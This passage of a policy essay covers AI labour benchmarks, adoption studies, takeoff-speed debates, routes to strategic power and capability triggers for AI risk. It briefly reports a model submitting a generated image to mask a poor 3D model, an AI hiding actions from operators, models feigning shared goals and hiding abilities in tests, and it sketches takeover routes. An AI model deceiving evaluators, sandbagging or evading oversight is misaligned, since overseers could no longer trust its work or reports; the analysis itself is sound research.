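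*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent completed 2.5 percent of projects. In the latest results, from July 2026, GPT-5.5 completed 6.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 percent, and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent, or about 38 of the 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Stronger models have come out since. Some of the rise comes from testing methods that draw out more of a model's ability. In the July tests, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its drafts, and Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50.

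An earlier report gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1 percent. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that the testers had finished only 218 projects because US export controls interrupted the evaluation. The same article reports that the median project took 11.5 hours of human work. Longer projects were no harder for the models, so a time horizon like METR's would not predict which freelance jobs AI can do.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which overstated the models' ability. After calibration on older models, the AI judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25 percent for human judges, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's work, compared with 8.33 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a picture from an image generator to cover for a poor 3D model. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which current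 agents are still bad at using.

In July 2026, the main obstacle to automating complete freelance projects was AI's limited ability. But the index counts only work that AI does without a person's help and that a client would accept. If a designer spends an hour correcting an agent's draft instead of ten hours starting from nothing, the automation rate doesn't rise, so AI could be very useful even with a rate of 15.8 percent.

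### The Danish records

Humlum and Vestergaard could link each person's answers about AI to official records of their pay and hours, which most researchers can't do. They received responses from 25,000 workers in 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. Using a method called *difference-in-differences*, they compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT came out. If users' pay had grown by 5 percent and non-users' by 4 percent, the estimated effect would be 1 percentage point.

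Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that chatbots had close to zero effect on earnings, hours and wages, with confidence intervals that exclude average effects larger than 2 percent. This was true even for people who used chatbots daily and reported large gains. They found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't hire, dismiss or pay differently from other workplaces.

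Lack of adoption can't explain why chatbot users' own pay didn't change. The productivity gains may have been too small to matter, or they may have been real but not led to higher pay. About 85 percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and a worker who gets more done may not be able to negotiate a raise. The study couldn't test whether output rose because its records of firms' revenue ended in 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard liken the situation to the bottom of a productivity J-curve.

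Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, often to office support or IT support, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. Too few users switched to affect the average. The data stop in December 2024, before agents could do long tasks, so the study is solid evidence about chatbots but much weaker evidence about what firms use now.

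### Risks that grow with use

Testing a model can show whether it could do a job, but not whether an employer will cut staff, reassign them or hire more. Adoption data can sometimes correct conclusions that seem obvious from capability. Since 2022, employment of young workers has fallen in the American occupations whose tasks AI could most easily help with, which looks like early job loss from AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in Denmark, but firms that had adopted chatbots weren't responsible for it, so something else may have been the cause, at least until the end of 2024.

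Evidence from 2026 points to slower hiring more than to layoffs. In a Census Bureau survey between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.0 percent of businesses said AI had reduced their employment in the past six months, 2.3 percent said it had increased their employment, and the rest reported no change, according to Tabarrok. Anthropic's interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and Anthropic itself now hires a smaller share of junior technical staff. The Census figures could miss slower hiring, because a firm that leaves a vacancy unfilled may well answer "no change".

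Freelancers have less protection than employees, and their market may react to AI sooner. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports on a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.26 million contracts on the freelance platform Upwork, which found that demand fell by about 7 percent in the categories most exposed to AI. Education, ratings and job history became worse predictors of who got hired, and the hourly rate became a better one. Clients seem to have changed what they pay for while AI was still failing at most full projects. The effect varies, since OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets for projects that involve AI.

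Forecasts of job loss need information on both AI capability and adoption. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* lets readers set the two separately, then models the American economy of 2030. In its scenarios, unemployment stays within its historical range when growth is up to about twice the normal rate. Wages and job prospects for knowledge workers suffer only when growth is faster than any in history, which requires AI that is both very capable and very widely used.

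Dependence is another risk that no test of a model can reveal. While trying to measure developers' speed, METR found that many no longer wanted to work without AI, and one compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Such dependence could make a model harder to withdraw. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for about three weeks in June 2026, customers could fall back on older models or their own skills. If most firms had rebuilt their work around one model and let those skills lapse, the same decision would be far more disruptive, and a company or government might hesitate to make it even in an emergency.

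Some harms also come from how people and a technology affect each other, so studying the technology alone cannot reveal them. Narayanan and Kapoor's later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the examples of AI companions and of chatbots that worsen some users' delusions by flattering them, both of which surprised most observers. But the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened.

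The slowest of these risks, *gradual disempowerment*, could also be the largest. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described it in a 2025 paper as a loss of human influence that could happen without a rogue AI or a sudden seizure of power. Governments depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and firms depend on them as workers and customers. This gives ordinary people some influence even where their formal rights are weak. If AI systems took over most of that work, institutions would have less reason to serve people, and people would have less power to object. Each step could make sense to whoever took it, as when a firm automates a department because its competitors have.

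Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that people will keep their influence by mostly moving into specifying and controlling what AI does. Adoption data could help settle the disagreement if they recorded how much control people exercise. Anthropic's figures are an early warning, because employees who lack the time to read what their agents produce are only partly supervising them. The Census Bureau's question doesn't measure this, since a business counts as using AI whether a person approves every decision or nobody reviews any.

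## When strategic power arrives before or after adoption

Forecasters often use growth in world output to date the arrival of powerful AI because economists already measure it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano did this in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", which considered how abruptly AI would go from useful to overwhelmingly powerful. According to AI Impacts, he defined a *slow takeoff* as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At 3 percent a year, roughly today's rate, output takes about 23 years to double.

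Christiano expects a slow takeoff because people can usually build a cruder version of a technology first. In his view, an AI slightly worse than the most powerful systems would transform the world almost as much. Anyone who gained a decisive strategic advantage would therefore do so in a world that AI had already visibly changed, and a government could treat accelerating economic growth as a warning.

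In a 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, said that world output might stay on trend until the world ended. He pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that regulators took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He also thought that a small gain in ability could produce a large jump in effect. For example, an AI that could hide 95 percent of its actions from its operators would have good reason to wait to act until it could hide all of them.

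The evidence since then partly supports both views. Weaker AI has been commercially useful, as Christiano expected, but the economy has absorbed it slowly, as Yudkowsky expected.

Small differences in growth rates can also change the result of Christiano's test. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose also that human output is 1 and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 1, because the total then rises from 2 to 4. Four years earlier AI output was 1/81, so the total grew from about 1.01 to 2 over those years. A little growth in human output makes that a full doubling, and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins at an AI output of 0.5, when the total rises from 1.5 to 3. Over the previous four years the total grew only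 from about 1 to 1.5, so the takeoff counts as fast.

The tripling example comes from a comment on the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast*. The commenter, apparently Christiano, had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to 40–50 percent, mostly because of cases close to the boundary. He expects people and AI to make each other more productive, which would slow the takeoff.

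### Two effects of one cause

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, and that GDP growth is a poor guide to when it will come.

His argument starts from the claim that faster growth would be an effect of better AI. Something else, such as fusion power, could in principle speed up the economy, but he thinks that unlikely within twenty years. A point of no return brought about by AI would also be an effect of better AI. The two effects might need different abilities, and each would take its own time to follow:

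date of faster growth = date of the abilities that raise growth + time to deploy them

date of the point of no return = date of the dangerous abilities + time to use them

Suppose AI that can run most offices appears in 2030 but doesn't noticeably raise growth until 2036. AI that can seize power appears in 2032 and needs only one year to do it. The point of no return then comes in 2033, three years before the growth, even though the dangerous ability arrived second. If the dangerous ability appeared in 2040 instead, growth would come five years before the point of no return. Kokotajlo concludes that anyone who expects the two dates to fall close together has to show that both the abilities and the delays are similar.

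Kokotajlo lists several ways for the point of no return to come before widespread adoption. Skill at politics or war might be easier to develop than the skills needed to speed up the whole economy. A takeover might also be quicker than building new factories and displacing established firms. Rival superpowers might hoard their best AI because it was so valuable, which would keep growth low. An AI might not need to conquer anyone if it could persuade those in charge to ignore the people calling for safeguards. In 2020 Kokotajlo described those people as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. Britain and the United States have since set up government bodies to test AI, so this route now looks harder.

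His historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. But world output was still on roughly the same trend as in antiquity, and its growth sped up sharply only around 1850. Conquerors could also start from a small advantage and build on it, as Hernán Cortés did when he took Mexico in two years.

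The example shows that a group can gain lasting power over others without faster growth. It is weaker evidence about a single technology, because Europeans conquered with ships and guns, while later growth came mainly from engines and factories. Kokotajlo admits that the analogy is far from perfect and suggests that computers and the internet may correspond to the ships, and AI to the steam engine. He also concedes that the point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth or years after it, but his case requires only that the order be uncertain.

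One objection Kokotajlo answers is that every measure is imperfect and growth is at least easy to measure. He prefers a vague definition of the right thing to a precise definition of the wrong one. He proposes judging takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return, including whether small failures give warning, how widely people recognise the risk, and whether many projects or only a few are at the frontier.

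Another objection is that large commercial uses will probably come before the danger, so their absence is evidence that it is far off. Kokotajlo partly accepts this and thinks the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better indicator than world output. Investors pay for profits they expect, so share prices could rise years before output does.

The last objection is that there are many more ways to be useful than to take over the world, so some economic growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that AI might have to automate about 30 percent of human tasks to accelerate growth, and that those tasks could well include enough to make a takeover possible. The 30 percent figure is his guess, and his reply works only if the dangerous abilities are not among the last to arrive. By his account, Christiano remained unconvinced, partly because AI products could have much shorter development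 cycles than earlier products and so reach the economy before much better AI existed.

### What a hundred copies cost

One of Kokotajlo's scenarios shows why strategic power might need little adoption. A government takes over its country's largest computing centres and trains a human-level AI so big that each hour of its thinking costs $10,000. The AI is worse than people at handling objects but better at science and at predicting human behaviour.

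An AI system that costs $10,000 an hour is 200 times as expensive as a worker who costs $50 an hour, so no ordinary firm would use it in that worker's place. The wait for wide adoption depends on how fast the price falls. If the price halved every year, it would reach $50 after about 7.6 years (ln 200 / ln 2). If it fell tenfold every year, the wait would be about 2.3 years.

A government that wanted 100 copies running day and night for 30 days would need 72,000 hours of thinking:

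100 copies × 24 hours × 30 days × $10,000 = $720 million

The United States spends more than that on defence in a single day. The government also has no customers to persuade, no old software to replace, and perhaps no regulator to satisfy. Sarma and colleagues note that organised opposition could slow AI's effect on the economy even when the technology works. Such opposition would do less to stop a secret programme, unless it led to limits on training the models.

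This calculation shows only that a rich buyer could afford the system. At 2,000 working hours a year, 72,000 hours is 36 years of one person's work, which people could do for $3.6 million. Spending the extra $716 million makes sense only if the copies can do something people can't, or can do it far faster or more secretly. A month of ordinary human-level work by these copies wouldn't give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. If power came from the quantity of human-level work, the buyer would need millions of copies, and the price would matter almost as much as it does to a firm.

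Hacking costs much less than Kokotajlo's hypothetical system. AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 each with closed models, so a group could run a great many of them for the price of one copy of that system.

### Research inside one company

A company can also use AI to improve its next AI before selling anything. Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks are unlikely to delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the ability exists. The industry is not heavily regulated, its staff like new tools, and a company frustrated by a slow supplier can start doing the supplier's work itself.

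Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy gives a rough idea of how much this feedback could matter. It estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to 100 percent. With his best-guess inputs, this takes about 12 years if only human investment drives progress, and about 5 years if AI also speeds up research, chip design and the economy. When Davidson varied the inputs to reflect his uncertainty, the median was about 3 years, and the middle 80 percent of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

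Davidson assumed that research on AI software and hardware would be somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. AI might therefore do most of that research by the time it could do a fifth of other work. He also guessed that AI able to do all cognitive work would lead to far more capable AI in less than a year, because it would increase software research effort more than tenfold.

The model leaves out delays in deployment, so it estimates what AI could do, not what firms would do with it. It also can't estimate when strategic abilities, such as superhuman persuasion or deception, will arrive. Nobody yet knows how strong the feedback is in practice, although METR's estimate that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled by autumn 2026 suggests that it has begun.

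Feedback matters for power because it can turn a short lead into a large one. Suppose one company is six months behind another on the same path. At the normal pace, the leader has six months' worth of extra progress. If its research has run ten times as fast for those six months, it has five years' worth. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months could be decisive" because it could separate roughly human-level AI from much more capable systems. People who share this view expect such AI to provide new weapons, or cyberattacks that could stop a nuclear power from retaliating.

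The follower would reach the fast stage six months later, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that it could. Very advanced AI might be decisive against rivals with today's AI but not against rivals only slightly behind, and each round of improvement might bring smaller gains than the last. Current security can't stop a determined state from stealing a model, and a state that feared subjugation might sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that AI leads erode quickly, partly because training keeps getting more efficient. Open models trail closed ones by a few months, which fits this.

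These are good reasons to doubt that a typical lead today is decisive. They apply less to a leader whose research had sped up tenfold in secret, because rivals can't steal or sabotage something they don't know about. Whether that lead would be decisive therefore depends heavily on whether the company could hide the speed-up for several months.

### The bomb and the power station

Nuclear technology is a clear case of strategic use before economic use. Physicists at the University of Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction in December 1942. The United States tested a bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid in 1954, and Britain opened Calder Hall, the first full-scale nuclear power station, in 1956.

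A nuclear power station had to produce electricity safely for decades at a price that could compete with coal, while the atomic bomb had to work only once, for a single customer willing to pay almost anything. An observer who tracked only nuclear power's share of electricity in 1945 would have missed the bomb's strategic importance.

Christiano has called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule that cruder versions come first. Yudkowsky, arguing the opposing side, used the Chicago reactor to make the same point. He said an almost-critical pile had existed an hour earlier but produced no useful power.

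The nuclear case is weaker evidence of a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had the only nuclear weapons for four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949, and still couldn't prevent Soviet control of Eastern Europe. It had few bombs at first and little wish to start another war. The Manhattan Project needed enormous factories and more than 100,000 workers to build the bomb, though it didn't need the wider economy to adopt the technology. An AI company already has most of the equivalent infrastructure in the data centres it built to serve customers.

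### Power through diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the usual focus on who invents a technology first is mistaken. In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he asks why some states adopted new technologies at scale more successfully than others, according to a summary from the university's Elliott School. In his theory, a country gains power when its schools, firms and institutions spread the technology widely, so adoption comes before any shift in power.

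In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) applied the idea to armed forces. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes military power through many separate uses and through greater industrial output, and that both take decades. Electricity is their main case. Armies and navies got searchlights, radio, and electric systems for aiming and firing guns, rather than the electric death rays that inventors and journalists predicted in the 1880s and 1890s.

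Each use of electricity needed its own adjustments. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, largely because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Radar became important only in the Second World War, more than fifty years after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated the radio waves it depends on. Electrified factories also changed what a country could produce. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the First World War.

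Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia to test whether a strong electrical industry mattered. Russia pioneered the jamming of enemy radio in 1904, but it had few electrical engineers and depended on foreign parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, its army had so little equipment and skill for secure communication that the Germans learned its marching orders, and they captured about 100,000 Russians. Russia stayed closer to Britain in submarines, which needed a much narrower set of skills. General backwardness is therefore a less likely explanation for the gap in electrical equipment, though this is one comparison between two countries.

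Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow electricity's path, with its largest military effects perhaps not complete until around the 2050s. They counted from the early 2010s, when current methods took off, but acknowledge that new technologies may now spread faster. Their forecast covers military effectiveness as a whole, so one very powerful use could still come much earlier. Submarines went from the first modern model in 1900 to substantial fleets in every leading navy by 1913.

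Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, asks how hard a new capability is to adopt. He calls this *adoption capacity*, and it depends on money and on how much an organisation has to change. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was devoted to its battleships and used the planes mainly to help them aim. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, so they turned carriers into mobile airfields and overtook the British. The Soviet Union tried for decades to do the same and failed.

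Horowitz expects militaries to struggle with AI for similar reasons. The US Air Force, which is dominated by fighter pilots, was slow to invest in drones, for example. He also thinks commercial AI could spread quickly between countries and leave the first adopter with little advantage, whereas AI from secret military research could give a longer lead. Ding and Dafoe disagree that commercial AI would spread so quickly, because a military that buys the same technology as its rival still needs engineers to apply it. But both accounts imply that a state gains little just from having a capability first.

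This is good evidence about fleets and armies, where thousands of people have to work differently, but it applies less well to an ability that a small team can use. A few dozen people can run AI hackers without retraining the navy. Horowitz also deliberately limited his analysis to narrow AI designed for particular tasks. And AI might do some of the engineering needed to install it, which searchlights and radios could not.

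### Factories and robots

Some kinds of power would need physical adoption even if the AI were extremely capable. The clearest example is Cotra's self-sufficient AI population, which would have to run mines, chip factories and power plants without people. Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years. In a debate with her, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate was fifty years (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*).

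Lee's doubts come mostly from watching robots. Six years ago, small delivery robots worked well on pavements and seemed about to appear everywhere, but they still haven't. Humanoid robots have clumsy hands, and a business couldn't use one whose elbow motor fails after a week. He thinks it could take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, durable robots.

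Cotra believes poor control software limits robots more than poor bodies do, so better AI could make existing designs much more useful. Her working figure for production is 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If production doubled every year, factories would have made 100 million after a little over 13 years. If it tripled, that would take about nine. Her ten-year forecast therefore requires very fast production growth, a smaller robot population than Lee expects, or some other technology. She takes the last possibility seriously because very intelligent AI might develop tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee thinks such a breakthrough could take decades.

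Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of work because it is profitable, and that more capable AI will learn quickly by trial and error. Her first reply depends on adoption, because AI would acquire the knowledge by working in the factories before any takeover.

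AI could take control while people still did its physical work, so Cotra also wants to know how many people it needs. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions. If that number fell to a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough. Lee doubts that a few thousand would be enough, because a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile. But he can imagine AI directing workers through earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them.

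### Which routes come first, and what outsiders could see

Whether strategic power arrives before or after adoption depends on what the holder of the AI needs from other people. The table is a judgement based on the arguments above, and a few of its entries could reverse. For example, strategic power from hacking might come after adoption if defenders used the same AI to repair their systems first.

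| Route to power | What the holder needs | Likely order | Evidence of a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | A few copies and skilled operators | Power first | Attacks that public models can't reproduce |
| Persuasion or political advice | A few copies and access to people in power | Power first | Very little |
| Rapid AI research in one company | Chips and research staff | Power first | A widening gap between internal and released models |
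| A new weapon | Laboratories, and perhaps large factories | Power before wide adoption | Tests, construction and unusual purchases |
| Better armed forces | Trained units and many engineers | Adoption first | Units equipped and exercises carried out |
| Industrial strength | Use across most of the economy | Adoption first | Productivity and output |
| AI that survives without people | Robots in mines, factories and power plants | Adoption in the AI industry first | Fewer people whose work is indispensable |

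The routes by which strategic power arrives before adoption also leave the fewest public traces, but outsiders could look for indirect signs. A company that moved much of its computing capacity from paying customers to its own research would be giving up revenue, which suggests it expected a large return. Continuing to run a model too expensive for anyone to buy would suggest the same about a company or government. Neither sign is proof, because the company might be training its next product.

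For the slower routes, Cotra proposes mapping every stage of AI production and counting the people each one still needs. For armed forces, *Engines of Power* suggests counting engineers and equipped units instead of prototypes. These counts would change over years and be hard to hide.

Kokotajlo's preferred measure, the market value of AI companies, moves faster than output, but it misses secret government projects, which have no share price, and abilities investors haven't heard of. Claims by the leading companies and states are even less reliable, because a company raising money has reason to exaggerate its lead and a state that fears sabotage has reason to hide one.

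## What a good trigger needs

A government that doesn't want to wait for adoption figures can decide in advance what to do when some other measurement reaches a certain level. Such a rule, called a *trigger*, has four parts: an indicator to measure, a threshold, an action to take, and a person responsible for making sure the action happens.

The company in the software example might adopt this trigger. When a model writes working attacks on ten of fifty test programs without human help, the head of security must give the maintainers of important software access to the model within fourteen days. The indicator is the number of programs the model can attack, and the threshold is ten.

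Without a threshold set in advance, managers would see the score first and then decide whether it was high. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that setting the limit beforehand makes this harder.

Without an agreed action, people have to devise one after the warning comes. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI models have already done, or nearly done, things a cautious person in 2020 might have listed as reasons to stop, such as pretending to share their developers' goals. The post concludes that companies should pause, because its author doesn't know which protections would now be appropriate.

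A good trigger names the person who must act on it, because otherwise everyone can assume that someone else is dealing with the problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gives the job to a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving deployments. But the officer works for the company that wants to release the model, so naming someone doesn't make the decision independent.

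### Response time and lead time

A trigger can have all four parts and still fire too late. *Response time* is the time people need to detect that an indicator has crossed its threshold, decide what to do and put protections in place. *Lead time* is the time between the trigger firing and the harm it is meant to prevent. The trigger works only if

response time < lead time.

Suppose a company's staff first use a new model on day 0 and the company releases it to everyone on day 105, the interval between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. An open model matches its hacking ability four to seven months after release, the range AISI measured in July 2026, which is between day 225 and day 315 at 30 days to a month. Defenders need 270 days to find and fix the flaws in their software and get users to install the fixes.

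| Defenders start | They finish | If open weights arrive on day 225 | If open weights arrive on day 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal use, day 0 | Day 270 | 45 days late | 45 days early |
| Partner release, day 42 | Day 312 | 87 days late | 3 days early |
| General release, day 105 | Day 375 | 150 days late | 60 days late |

Defenders who wait for general release are too late in every case. Those who start on day 0 finish inside the window, so they have only a 50% chance of being ready if every day in it is equally likely. To be sure of finishing in time, they would have to do the work in less than 225 days.

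The 270 days are an assumption, and the real figure would vary by type of software. The calculation also assumes that the harm starts when an open model catches up, and that nobody steals the weights or gets past the closed model's safeguards before then. Most importantly, it assumes that defenders can start on day 0, although they wouldn't know the model existed unless the company told them. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview to its partners on day 42, so the table includes a row for that day.

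The result is sensitive to the open-weight lag. With AISI's earlier range of 6 to 10 months, the open model would come out between day 285 and day 405. Defenders who started on day 0 would finish 15 days before the earliest date, and those who waited for release would finish on day 375, 30 days before the latest date. A rule that had a fair chance of working with the 2025 lag would therefore fail with the mid-2026 lag.

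Writing a trigger can shorten the response, because a company and its partners can decide in advance what to do. If that decision would otherwise take 60 of the 270 days, the response takes only 210. Starting on day 0, they would finish before the window opens.

### If-then commitments

Companies usually base their triggers on capability because it is the earliest sign closely tied to danger. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay release or further development if those protections aren't ready.

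In Karnofsky's main example, a model crosses the threshold, which he calls a tripwire, if its advice would give an attacker a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagines an attacker with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise. The developer may then release the model only if determined people reliably fail to get this advice from the released version, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release the model, or even keep it.

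The rule is attractive because people can agree to it without agreeing on a forecast. Someone who expects a model to meet the trigger next year will expect strong protections then, while someone who thinks no model will ever meet it will expect to pay for little more than testing. But people will disagree again when the tests give an unclear answer.

The most direct test of whether a model helps novices make a weapon would be to give it to them and have them try, but nobody can run that test. Testers can give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps, but this is slow and expensive. More often they ask the model questions that are much easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions probably lacks the harder ability, but passing them doesn't show that a model has it.

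By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end, so detection alone had used up the lead time. Anthropic put the stronger protections in place anyway, which was the right response to an inconclusive test, but it found that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

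### The buffer that nobody could measure

Karnofsky's remedy for late detection is a *buffer*, which means acting when tests suggest that a capability is near, before it is clearly present. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) tried to quantify this buffer in terms of *effective compute*, roughly the computing power needed to produce an equally able model without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would trigger while a model would still need a sixfold increase in effective compute to reach the dangerous level, and to repeat them each time effective compute had grown fourfold. A model that just missed triggering one test would then still have at least a 1.5-fold margin at the next.

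A buffer defined as a ratio of effective compute gives less warning as AI progress speeds up, while hospitals and software maintainers still need as much time as before. In 2024 Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes ln 6 / ln 35 ≈ 0.5 years, or about six months, and the 1.5-fold margin lasts about six weeks. If progress doubled in speed, as METR thinks it may have done by autumn 2026, these times would halve to about three months and three weeks.

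Anthropic never relied on these figures. To place a test six times below the danger level, its staff needed to know how well a model would score with a sixth of a dangerous model's effective compute, but no dangerous model existed yet. Anthropic later admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that staff had used observations and rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was small because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that precise predictions might become necessary.

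In October 2024 the company dropped the number, saying the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support it. Staff would instead have to make a reasoned case that a model was far enough below each threshold, or treat the model as having crossed it. This approach is better because it starts the response when testers can no longer rule the capability out, but it gives outsiders no estimate of how many months of warning they have.

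### Limits on risk

A capability threshold is only an indirect way to limit harm. Koessler and colleagues discuss *risk thresholds*, which do so more directly by setting how likely a harm of a given severity may be. American aviation rules cap the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year for each plant, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests capping the chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have been possible without AI at 0.01 percentage points.

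Risk thresholds let a company compare the risks of hacking and biological weapons on one scale, and they account for everything that could keep a capability from causing a disaster. Koessler and colleagues think companies have focused on whether a capability *could* cause great harm and neglected how likely that harm is, which can make their thresholds too strict. For example, a model that knows a lot of biology is less dangerous if suppliers check every order of synthetic DNA.

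The suggested limit is hard to apply because nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Suppose a model would raise a terrorist group's chance of success by 5 percentage points, and one group makes a serious attempt every 50 years. The added risk is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 a year, or 0.1 percentage points. If the limit of 0.01 percentage points applies to each year, this risk is ten times too high. A company that assumed one attempt every 500 years would get exactly 0.01 percentage points and could release the model. No one could prove either assumption wrong, and the company would profit from the second.

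Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. That seems right for now. Aircraft engineers can check their estimates against a very large number of flights, but AI has no comparable record of catastrophes or near misses.

### Six things to measure

Besides capability and risk, a rule can depend on how much computing power went into a model, who has access to it, how many people use it, or what damage it has done.

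| Indicator | When it fires | Typical false alarm | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | A large model with no dangerous ability | Train a small model on a larger one's answers |
| Capability | During training or testing | A model that has memorised similar tests | Make little effort to draw out the ability |
| Internal deployment | When staff first use the model | Almost any new model | Describe the use as testing |
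| Release | When outsiders get access | Most new models | Keep the model for internal use |
| Adoption share | Months or years after release | Trivial use that counts as adoption | Change the survey question |
| Observed harm | After the damage | Harm that had another cause | Keep the incident quiet |

Training compute is the only one of these that a developer knows before the model exists, and it is easy to measure. That makes it a useful first filter, and some legislators already use it as one. But compute predicts danger only loosely, and less well each year. Of the 35-fold annual growth in Anthropic's estimate, only a factor of 4.2 came from more compute. The other factor of about 8.4 came from better methods, although part of that figure is an informal guess. If methods kept improving at that rate, a model trained a year from now would be about as capable as one trained today with eight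 times as much compute, and a fixed compute threshold would not account for that gain.

Unlike other indicators, a capability test can also fail because the model being tested interferes with it. Anthropic's 2023 policy warned that a sufficiently capable model with the wrong goals might hide its abilities during some tests.

Internal deployment and release are convenient times to require a test, though neither is by itself evidence of how dangerous a model is. Outsiders normally see only the release.

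Adoption figures usually change slowly, but they can jump when a survey adds a new question, as the Census Bureau's did. Narayanan and Kapoor still want regulators to watch these figures. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that regulators would be in trouble if AI spread through consequential work before anyone could intervene, though they had seen no sign of this.

Evidence of observed harm can be incomplete or disputed, so it isn't always the most solid basis for a trigger. The AI Incident Database, a public list of cases in which AI went wrong, takes its entries from news reports, so it leaves out cases that journalists missed or didn't consider newsworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor point to social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do. A trigger that required proof of harm from those algorithms might not have fired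 yet.

Early indicators produce more false alarms, so they should trigger inexpensive actions. Suppose 40 models a year pass a compute threshold and 2 of them are dangerous. Banning all 40 would stop 38 harmless products. Testing all 40 costs much less. If the tests catch both dangerous models and wrongly flag one in ten of the others, about six releases would be delayed for a closer look, which is reasonable for catching the two dangerous ones. Koessler and colleagues similarly use compute to decide which models to examine and capability to decide which need stronger protection.

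### Which indicator suits which harm

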